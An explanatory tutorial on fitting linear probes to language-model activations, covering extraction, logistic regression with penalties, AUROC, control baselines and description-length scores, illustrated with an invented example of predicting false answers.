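# Linear probes on model activations: fitting them, bootstrapping their uncertainty, and telling prediction from causation

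## What is an activation probe, and what does its score measure?

A linear probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict a label such as "this answer is false", without changing the network itself. If the probe predicts the label well on new examples, the activations contain information about the label that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers use probes to study what a language model represents, and some hope to use them to flag a false answer before anyone relies on it.

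A probe's score comes from a limited sample of prompts, so another sample would have given a somewhat different number. The bootstrap estimates a range for the score by resampling the data. Even a good score with a narrow range doesn't show that the activations cause the behaviour, because a probe can predict a behaviour from activations that play no part in producing it. Testing for causation requires changing the activations and observing what the model does.

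### From text to activations

Modern language models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part (often called an MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.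 The model repeats this process for each token it produces.

What matters most for probing is how the layers pass their results along. At each token position there is one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and it is simply the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have written. After layer 3, for example, the vector at some token is

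h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

where e is the token's embedding and aᵢ and mᵢ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer i added. What a layer has added stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and token for a given input, though some papers use the word for a single entry of that vector. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 9,600 residual-stream activations, counting one per layer and token. Anyone training a probe has to choose which of these to use.

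Elhage and colleagues also point out that one could rotate the whole space of the residual stream, and rotate the weights that read from it and write to it to match, without changing the model's behavior. So there is little reason to expect that a single entry, such as number 1,702, stands for "false". It makes more sense to look for a direction across many entries, and a linear probe is a way of finding one.

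### Training a classifier while the network stays fixed

For a label with two values, the probe computes a single number from the activation h:

score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The probe's only learned parameters are the weights w and the offset b. Fitting sets them so that positive training examples tend to get high scores and negative ones low scores. A logistic function then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. The weight vector w is the probe direction, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the predicted probability of a positive.

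Probing is older than language models and came from brain research. In functional MRI, a scanner estimates blood flow in tens of thousands of small volumes called voxels. In 2001 Haxby and colleagues showed that viewing faces, houses, shoes and other objects produced distinct patterns across many voxels, and other groups soon began training classifiers on such patterns. *Beyond mind-reading* (Norman, Polyn and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the results and described the method in four steps: choose the voxels, assemble labelled patterns of activity, train a classifier on some of them, and test it on patterns not used in training. Probing a model follows the same steps, with the entries of an activation in place of voxels.

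Most of those studies used linear classifiers, for a reason that also applies to activation probes. A linear classifier only adds up the evidence that each voxel provides separately, so it beats chance only if some voxels are individually sensitive to what is being classified. Norman and colleagues note that a more powerful classifier, such as a multi-layer network, can learn to recognise the emotion on a face from a bitmap photograph, although no single pixel carries information about emotion. If such a classifier does well on brain activity, it is hard to tell whether the brain region or the classifier made the distinction.

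Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to artificial networks and gave it the name still used today. They attached a linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and blocked the classifiers' training signal from flowing back into it, so that training the probes did not change the network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. Their best-known result comes from ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe after the first of its 16 residual blocks misclassified 94% of the validation images, and a probe after the last misclassified 31%. The error fell at nearly every block in between.

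Part of that fall may come from later probes having more inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel of the image features into one number, which gave early probes 256 numbers and the last ones 2,048. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across the six blocks that all had 1,024 channels. The trend therefore looks real, even if the early and last probes are not quite comparable.

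A network computes its later layers from its earlier ones, so a later layer can't contain more information about the photograph's class than the photograph did. Yet the probes do better with depth, so their scores must measure how easily a linear classifier can use the information rather than how much there is. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with the raw hexadecimal dump of a picture file. The dump contains more information, but a person couldn't use it to decide whether to run from a lion.

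They also used probes to find a fault in a network. They built a deliberately bad 128-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, with a shortcut that bypassed the first half. The network still trained, so the fault wasn't visible in its loss, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half.

Probes on language models have kept the same form. For instance, in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) take the residual-stream activation at a given layer and token position, subtract the average activation, and train linear probes on the result. They do this at 19 points during the training of two small open models to track when properties such as a word's part of speech become decodable. A property is decodable if a stated kind of probe can predict it from the activations better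 than a stated baseline.

### Accuracy and AUROC

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. It requires a threshold, such as counting every probability above 0.5 as a prediction of "false answer". It also depends on how common the label is. If a model answers truthfully 95% of the time, a useless probe that always predicts "truthful" is 95% accurate.

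Much of the probing literature therefore reports the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives that a classifier correctly flags against the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, as the threshold falls. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains that this area is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the classifier ranks the negative example higher more often than the positive one.

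This gives a way to compute it by hand. Take every possible pair of one positive and one negative example. Score the pair 1 if the positive ranks higher, ½ if the two tie and 0 if the negative ranks higher, then average. Suppose a probe gives three false answers (the positives) the probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three true answers (the negatives) 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. There are nine pairs:

| | Negative: 0.6 | Negative: 0.4 | Negative: 0.1 |
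|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive: 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive: 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The entries add up to 7.5, so the AUROC is 7.5 / 9 ≈ 0.83. Hanley and McNeil do the same calculation with one reader's ratings of 109 CT images, 51 from patients with disease and 58 from patients without it. These images form 2,958 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.893.

With a threshold of 0.5, accuracy in the small example is 4 out of 6, because the probe misclassifies the positive at 0.4 and the negative at 0.6. Halving all six probabilities puts them all below 0.5, so the probe predicts "true answer" every time and accuracy drops to 3 out of 6. The AUROC is still 0.83, because halving leaves the order unchanged. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing probes, but you can't tell from a good AUROC where to put the threshold, or whether a threshold that works on one set of prompts will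 work on another.

### What the label is a label of

Researchers train probes on two rather different kinds of label, and it is easy to slide between them.

Sometimes the label is a property of the input. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) gave language models sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" and trained probes on the activation at the closing period to recover the subject, verb and object, which they did with high accuracy. Whether a statement in the prompt is false is another label of this kind. We can assign these labels before running a model, and they are the same for every model.

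In other cases the label is something the model goes on to do, such as answering falsely. The researcher has to let the model answer and then grade the answer, so two models can get different labels on the same prompt. Norman and colleagues make a similar distinction in brain research between decoding what a person is looking at and decoding a state that can't be determined by inspecting the stimulus, such as whether someone is lying about the identity of a playing card.

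Whether a language model's input contains a false statement and whether the model answers falsely are different labels. A model may read a false statement and correctly reject it, or give a false answer to a question that contains no false statement. A probe trained to detect false statements may therefore score very well on a model that never gives a false answer. Calling a probe for either label "a lie detector" would hide this difference, and a reported AUROC means little unless the reader knows which label it was computed for.

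A probe's score, on either kind of label, is only predictive evidence, meaning evidence that activations and a label vary together when the network runs undisturbed. Causal evidence would have to show that changing an activation, with the input held fixed, changes the network's behaviour.

Norman and colleagues wrote in 2006 that finding information in a brain region does not guarantee that the region plays a causal role in behaviour, and Wang and colleagues make the same point about language models. The 2006 review includes an example from Haynes and Rees, who showed people striped patterns, masked so that they could not consciously perceive which way the stripes ran. The subjects guessed the orientation no better than chance, yet a linear classifier could decode it from their visual cortex with better than chance accuracy.

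### A running example

The following example is invented, and so are all its numbers. It is there to make the later calculations concrete.

A researcher wants to predict when a language model will answer a question falsely. For each prompt, she records one activation of 4,096 numbers at a fixed layer and at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins to answer. She labels the prompt positive if the answer turns out to be false, so the label describes the model's behaviour. She groups the prompts by scenario, with five paraphrases of each. For simplicity, we assume that the model answers either all five paraphrases of a scenario falsely or none of them, so they share a label.

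| | Scenarios | Paraphrases of each | Prompts | Positive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 100 | 5 | 500 | 250 |
| Test set | 40 | 5 | 200 | 100 |

A researcher trains a linear probe on 500 training prompts and gets an AUROC of 0.85 on 200 test prompts. No scenario appears in both sets, and half the scenarios in each are positive.

By the pair-counting rule, the test set has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of a positive and a negative prompt, and the positive prompt scores higher in the equivalent of 8,500 of them. These pairs provide less evidence than their number suggests because, as Hanley and McNeil warned, they are not all independent. Each prompt appears in 100 pairs, and the prompts come in groups of five that differ only in wording, so the 10,000 comparisons come from only 40 separate situations.

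## How are activations extracted and a logistic probe fitted?

To fit a probe, a researcher first turns her prompts into a table of numbers, with one row per prompt and one column per entry of the activation. In the running example, the training table has 500 rows and 4,096 columns, plus a column of labels. She makes many of the choices that affect the result before fitting, when she decides which activations to include.

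### Recording the activations

Researchers usually save activations with a hook, a small function attached to one part of the network. The software calls the hook every time that part produces an output, and the hook saves a copy without changing the computation. Storage limits how much is worth saving. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer, the last-token activations of 500 prompts come to 500 × 32 × 4,096 ≈ 66 million numbers, or about 130 MB at two bytes each. Saving every token of 100-token prompts would take 13 GB.

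She can attach the hook at several sites. A probe on the residual stream at layer 20 may pick up information that layer 3 wrote. To find out what one component contributes, she can instead record the output of a single feed-forward part (MLP) or a single attention head, one of the units that work in parallel inside an attention part. A good score there locates the information more precisely, but a poor score may only mean that another component carries it.

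The token position limits what a probe can detect. Attention only carries information forward, so an activation can't depend on later tokens. The last prompt token is the first position where the model has processed the whole prompt, and the model hasn't yet written any of its answer. An activation from a few tokens into the answer might give a better AUROC, but partly because the model has already written some of the words that determine the label.

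If the label describes a whole passage, the researcher may prefer to pool the activations of many tokens into one vector, for instance by averaging them or by taking the largest value (max pooling). Pooling covers more of the text but can dilute a property that only a few tokens show. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the last token with max pooling for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The last token separated the classes better in all six combinations of concept and model. The texts were answers to questions and Yelp reviews, so I wouldn't assume the same for long documents.

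### Keeping scenarios together

The researcher then divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. In the running example, all five paraphrases of a scenario have to go in the same set. If she instead drew 200 of the 700 prompts at random for testing, more than 99% of them would have at least one paraphrase in the training set. Since paraphrases share a label, a probe could score well on the test set by recognising scenarios from the training set, without detecting anything that false answers have in common.

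The same problem arises when many activations come from one text. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, recorded activations at every token while two open models reasoned step by step. They inserted each activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the activation by whether that answer was correct. Activations from the same chain of reasoning are very similar, so Mehrafarin and Konstas divided the questions, rather than the activations, into five parts and scored each part with a probe trained on the other four. No probe was therefore tested on a chain that had supplied any of its training data. The average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

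After splitting, most researchers standardise the activations. For each entry j, they subtract the training mean mⱼ and divide by the training standard deviation sⱼ:

zⱼ = (hⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

Both numbers should come from the training set alone, because otherwise information about the test prompts leaks into the fit. Standardising matters because the scale of activations is rather arbitrary. Sadeghi and Becker report that the average variance per entry within a class is about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. A penalty that is mild for one model could therefore be far too strong for the other.

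A probe fitted to standardised activations z has weights for z, not for the original activations h. Dividing each weight by the standard deviation sⱼ gives the probe direction in the original coordinates. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) does this before comparing directions. Without this step, the direction is different whenever the standard deviations differ between coordinates.

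### The loss and the penalty

For training prompt i with standardised activation zᵢ, the probe's probability of a positive is

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·zᵢ + b)))

With yᵢ = 1 for positives and yᵢ = 0 for negatives, fitting means finding the w and b that minimise

L = −Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The sum is the logistic loss. If the probe gives a positive prompt a probability of 0.9, that prompt adds 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.4 it adds 0.92, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. The last term is the L2 penalty, which grows with the squared length of w. Its strength is set by λ, which has to be chosen separately. For any λ above zero, exactly one w minimizes the total, so the result doesn't depend on where the software starts its search.

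Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives a useful description of that best w:

w = (1/λ) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) zᵢ

The weight vector is a weighted sum of the training activations. Activations from positive examples are added and those from negative examples are subtracted, each in proportion to the probe's remaining error on that example.

Some researchers take λ from earlier work. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses λ = 10 on standardised activations, a setting from a 2025 study at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The same number can give very different penalties in different programs, because some average the loss over examples instead of summing it, and others take the inverse of λ as input.

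The alternative is cross-validation within the training set. In the running example, the researcher divides her 100 training scenarios into five folds of 20, with ten positive scenarios in each. For each combination of layer and penalty, she trains on the 400 prompts in four folds, computes the AUROC on the 100 prompts in the fifth, and repeats this until she has held out each fold once. With 32 layers and six penalties, this takes 960 fits. She keeps the combination with the highest average AUROC, refits the probe on all 500 prompts and scores it once on the test set. The cross-validation average for that combination slightly overestimates the probe's performance, because she chose the combination for having the highest average.

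Fixing the layer beforehand avoids some of this searching. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer about 44% of the way through each model before running their experiments. When they later tried ten depths, the AUROC at the chosen layer, averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best in every model. Their choice worked well for those concepts, but other labels may be decodable only at particular depths.

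### A correctness probe for arithmetic

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) specify most of these choices in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They wanted to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would correctly solve problems such as "44 + 22 =", so the label describes the model's behaviour. Each problem had two or three terms of two or three digits, and the prompt included one solved example.

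| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Training data | 2,000 problems in numerals: 1,600 answered correctly, 400 incorrectly |
| Token | Last token of the prompt |
| Site | Residual stream for one probe, MLP units for another |
| Classifier | Logistic regression with class weights |
| Layer and penalty | Five-fold cross-validation, with equal shares of correct answers in each fold |
| Selected layer | 25, for both probes |
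| Cross-validated AUROC | 0.93 (residual stream), 0.92 (MLP units) |

Without class weights, the loss would mostly reflect the 1,600 correct answers. In this dataset, a common scheme gives each incorrect answer four times the weight of a correct one, so that both classes contribute equally.

The folds were balanced but not grouped. This seems fine for separate sums in a single format. It would not be fine if the data included both "44 + 22" and "forty-four plus twenty-two", because the two could end up in different folds. De Varda and colleagues trained the probes only on numerals and later applied them to problems written out in English, Spanish and Italian, so the AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.92 describe numerals only. They are also the scores of the selected layer and penalty, and they come from one preprint and one model.

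### More dimensions than examples

Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 entries, and the probe has one weight for each. Even 2,000 training problems are fewer than the number of weights, and the running example has only 500 prompts. With fewer examples than weights, a linear classifier can fit the training data perfectly whatever the labels are.

Suppose we assign +1 or −1 to each of the 500 training prompts by flipping a coin, and look for a w and b such that w·hᵢ + b equals the assigned number for every prompt. This gives 500 linear equations with 4,097 unknowns. A solution exists, so a probe can fit these random labels exactly, as long as the activations are in general position, which roughly means that no activation is redundant given the others. Exact duplicates would break this condition, but paraphrases usually produce slightly different activations.

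Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 covers larger samples too. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time and counting how many labellings remain separable. For n points in general position in d dimensions, and a classifier with an offset, the number of separable labellings is

C = 2 × [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d) ]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. Three points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is all 2³ labellings. Four points give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that fail are those that put diagonally opposite corners in the same class.

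In general, a linear classifier in d dimensions can separate up to d + 1 points under every labelling, and at 2(d + 1) points it can still separate exactly half of the labellings. With 4,096 dimensions, those numbers are 4,097 and 8,194. Perfect training accuracy on 500 prompts is therefore no evidence that the activations contain anything about false answers. The AUROC of 0.85 in the running example is informative because the researcher measured it on scenarios not used for fitting.

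Separable data also leave the logistic loss without a minimum unless a penalty is added. If some w and b classify every training prompt correctly, doubling both makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss. Repeated doubling brings the loss ever closer to zero, but no finite weights make it zero. Statisticians say that the maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist in this case.

Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when this happens if the labels really do depend on the inputs. They assume normally distributed inputs and let n and d grow together with a fixed ratio d/n below 1. There is then a threshold h. If d/n is below h, the probability that the estimate exists tends to 1, and if d/n is above h, it tends to 0. The threshold is

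h = min over t₀, t₁ of E[(t₀Y + t₁V − Z)₊²]

Here Y is the label (coded as ±1), V is Y times a standard normal variable X that carries the signal, and Z is independent standard normal noise. The subscript + replaces negative values with zero.

With balanced labels and no signal, the expression in the brackets is symmetric around zero. Its positive half then contributes half of its mean square, or ½(t₀² + t₁² + 1), which has a minimum of ½ at t₀ = t₁ = 0. This agrees with Cover's result that, for random labels, the estimate exists only with more than about two examples per dimension. A real signal lowers the threshold because classes that differ are easier to separate. Unbalanced labels also lower it. With 90% of labels in one class and no signal, the threshold is 0.255, or nearly four examples per dimension. In simulations with 4,000 examples and such labels, the estimate existed in every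 run with d/n below 0.24 and in none with d/n above 0.28.

The running example has d/n = 4,096 / 500 ≈ 8.2, far too high for an unpenalised fit to work. The researcher would need more than 8,192 prompts to bring d/n below ½, and more still if the activations do predict false answers. Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, note that the threshold doesn't depend on the covariance of the inputs, so correlations between entries of the activation don't change this. They also show that where the estimate exists, its weights are too large on average and vary more than the textbook formulas predict. So with a sample just past the threshold, w would be finite, but she couldn't trust its individual entries.

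### What the penalty selects

With a penalty, a single finite w is best again, but that w depends on the penalty. The 500 training activations span at most 500 of the 4,096 dimensions, so adding a vector perpendicular to all of them to w would leave every training prediction unchanged, though it might change predictions on new prompts. The training data therefore don't determine the component of w perpendicular to the activations. The penalty sets that component to zero, because any other value would make w longer without reducing the loss.

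Within the remaining dimensions, w depends on the penalty strength λ through the formula w = (1/λ) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) zᵢ. When λ is very large, w is close to zero and every pᵢ is close to the share of positives, which is ½ in the running example. All positives then have equal weight in the sum, as do all negatives, so w points along the difference between the two class means.

When λ is very small and the data are separable, the probe gives the correct labels of most training prompts probabilities close to 1, so yᵢ − pᵢ is nearly zero for them. The sum then depends mainly on the few prompts closest to the boundary. As λ approaches zero, the direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. Because the logistic probe direction depends on λ, a paper that reports the direction should also report λ.

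### Three directions from the same data

Two methods besides logistic regression find a direction that distinguishes two classes, and both have closed-form solutions. Here, μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the positive and negative classes, and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how much the activation entries vary and how they vary together.

| Method | Direction | What it depends on |
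|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | μ₁ − μ₀ | The two averages |
| Linear discriminant | Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) | The averages and the variation within classes |
| Logistic regression | The w that minimises L | Every example, most of all those the probe finds hard |

The linear discriminant gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class differ a lot. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC, and logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data. With 500 prompts, however, the estimated Σ has 4,096 rows and columns but a rank of at most 498, so it has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore use (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means, as it does in logistic regression with a large penalty.

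Logistic regression and the difference of means give closer directions in some cases than in others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Averaged over layers, the cosine for compassion was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of about 37 degrees. The two classes overlapped more for honesty in Qwen, and the paper's explanation is that the logistic boundary rotates away from the class means to classify the overlapping examples better.

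The directions also differ in how well they reproduce. *Concept Direction Reliability* splits the topics in its data into two halves, computes a direction from each half and compares the two, repeating this for 20 splits. For English text and last-token activations in one small model, the agreement was 0.86 for the difference of means and 0.52 for logistic regression. With activations averaged over tokens, it fell to 0.72 and 0.18. For Yoruba text, neither method gave a reproducible direction (0.11 and −0.02). The paper used a fixed penalty and didn't choose the layer for stable probes, so better-tuned logistic probes might narrow the gap.

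In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the difference of means, a covariance-adjusted version of it and logistic regression all cleanly separated the two classes on Llama-3.1-8B, so good classification doesn't tell us which direction to prefer. The choice matters more when someone interprets the direction or adds it to the activations to steer the model.

### A weight on a coordinate without signal

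It is tempting to read a large weight as a sign that the corresponding entry carries the property. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed why this fails, using an example with two measurements:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

x₁ and x₂ contain the same noise, as when two electrodes on the scalp both pick up the heartbeat but only one picks up the brain activity of interest. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ removes the noise and leaves the signal, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The weight on x₂ is as large in magnitude as the weight on x₁, even though x₂ contains no signal.

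We can check this with four invented examples, where the signal is +1 for positives and −1 for negatives, and the noise is either +2 or −2:

| Label | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | +2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Positive | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Negative | +2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Negative | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The positives have a mean of (1, 0) and the negatives a mean of (−1, 0). Their difference is (2, 0), which has the direction (1, 0) and correctly shows that only x₁ differs between the classes. But this direction classifies worse than the weights (1, −1), which have an AUROC of 1. By the pair-counting rule, x₁ alone has an AUROC of 3 / 4 = 0.75, because the positive at x₁ = −1 ranks below the negative at x₁ = 1.

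Sadeghi and Becker's formula connects the two answers. The covariance matrix within the classes has 4 in every position, which gives a direction proportional to (1, −4/(4 + λ)):

| λ | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 4 | (1, −½) | 0.875 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.75 |

On these four examples, the direction of the logistic regression weights also tends to (1, −1) as the penalty λ approaches zero and to (1, 0) as λ grows. A researcher who took the weights at face value could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether x₂ matters by changing only λ.

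The uninformative measurement can even get the larger weight. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Correlated noise makes (1, 2) the best weights, so the classifier gives twice as much weight to the second measurement, whose mean is the same in both classes.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels and 1,000 samples each, and compared the fitted weights with the true pattern of the signal across the channels. The correlation was 0.44 for unpenalised logistic regression and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. The penalty helped in this case, but the classifiers still put large weights on an area with no signal. Those weights were stable across repetitions and would have passed a significance test. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

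Their remedy for linear classifiers is to compute the covariance between each measurement and the classifier's score. In the four examples, the score x₁ − x₂ has a covariance of 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, which recovers (1, 0). In the simulation, patterns computed this way correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99. For the linear discriminant, the result is always proportional to the difference of class means. Mehrafarin and Konstas cite this work as their reason for building directions from class means rather than from their probes' weights.

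The remedy depends on a classifier that has removed the noise. If we use x₁ alone as the score, its covariances with x₁ and x₂ are 5 and 4, and x₂ again looks important because x₁ still contains the noise they share. The difference of means also cannot separate the labelled property from whatever else differs between the classes. If the prompts that lead to false answers are also longer, the difference of means will include the effect of length, and a probe may get much of its score from length.

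## What must a probe's score be compared with?

A probe can easily beat the chance AUROC of 0.5, because the prompts that a model answers falsely may differ from its other prompts in many ways. Suppose that in the running example 80 of the 100 positive test prompts are long, but only 20 of the 100 negative ones are. A probe that detects only length would rank the positive prompt higher in 80 × 80 = 6,400 of the 10,000 pairs and tie in another 3,200. Each tie counts as half, so the probe's AUROC would be (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80.

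Length is a confound here, meaning a property that is correlated with the label in the data and lets a probe score well without detecting the labelled property. The researcher's 0.85 is much less impressive compared with 0.80 than with 0.5. Each baseline below addresses a different explanation for a high score, and no single baseline addresses every explanation.

### Random labels for each word

Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could predict parts of speech well by recognising each word and memorising its tag, even if the activations contained nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising. For every word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 tags at random and gave it to all occurrences of that word, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar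 doesn't help a probe predict the tags in this control task. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

Their activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
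| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real tags. The largest probe's score on the random tags shows that it could have reached most of its real-tag score by memorising, which is a good reason to prefer the linear probe. But even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang suggest comparing them to craftspeople, because a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn as well as on the activations.

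Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps the probe predict both the real tags and the random ones.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the method because the activations do contain the word's identity, so a high score on random tags isn't due to the probe alone. It is also unclear why a probe should lose credit for memorising, since knowing a word's part of speech partly depends on memory.

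For behaviour labels, the main difficulty is finding something to attach the random labels to. It has to recur in both the training and test sets, such as a topic. If the researcher in the running example instead drew a random label for each scenario, no probe could predict the test labels, because no test scenario appears in training. The control AUROC would be about 0.5, and she would learn nothing new about her probe.

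Mehrafarin and Konstas found that, in step-by-step reasoning, activations from early in a chain led to a correct answer more often than later ones, so their probes could score well by detecting position. To test for this, they trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for the Llama model and 0.26 for the Qwen model, so position alone can't account for their scores.

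High selectivity doesn't show that a representation genuinely encodes the target property. In the example above, a probe that detects only length would be highly selective, because it would do well on the real labels and badly on random labels for topics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign of genuine encoding.

### How much effort the score takes

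Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data or numbers of parameters. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that takes these differences into account. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes log₂(1/p) bits. This is the logistic loss measured in bits, which is 0.15 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 0.5.

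Bob also needs the probe. In the online code, Alice sends a first block of labels without compression. Both of them train the same probe on it and use that probe to code the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

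The labels for the running example's 500 training prompts take 500 bits uncompressed. Suppose the first 100 labels take 100 bits, the next 100 take 0.9 bits each using a probe trained on the first 100, and the last 300 take 0.7 bits each using a probe trained on the first 200. The total is 100 + 90 + 210 = 400 bits. If the probe saved no bits until it was trained on 400 prompts, and only then reached 0.7 bits per label, the total would be 400 + 70 = 470 bits. As with cross-validation folds, all prompts from the same scenario should go in the same block.

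Voita and Titov repeated the comparison of real and random tags with this score, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word embeddings, which don't use context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, and the real ones took 173. On the first contextual layer, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. Code length was also more stable than accuracy, which ranked the two contextual layers differently depending on the random seed.

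A second version of the score, the variational code, counts the number of bits needed to send the probe's weights directly and prunes the weights the probe doesn't need. Pruning left 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer for the real tags and 137 to 481 for the random tags.

One could object that all this effort is beside the point if the aim is to find out what information the activations contain. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define that information as

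I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation R. As in Alain and Bengio's image network, processing can't add information about the label. If no two sentences produce the same activations, which is a mild assumption, it doesn't lose any either. The activations then hold exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, and we know this before training a single probe.

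The same argument applies to labels for the model's behaviour, such as whether its answer is false. The model computes its answer from the prompt, so someone able to run the model could work out from the prompt how likely a false answer is.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, since a weaker one only underestimates the information in the activations. But their results show that the estimate also depends on what the probe can learn from a finite dataset. They compared activations from BERT, an early transformer, with vectors from fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's activations determine the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information about its part of speech as the fastText vector does. Yet the estimates were higher for BERT than for fastText in only five of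 eleven languages.

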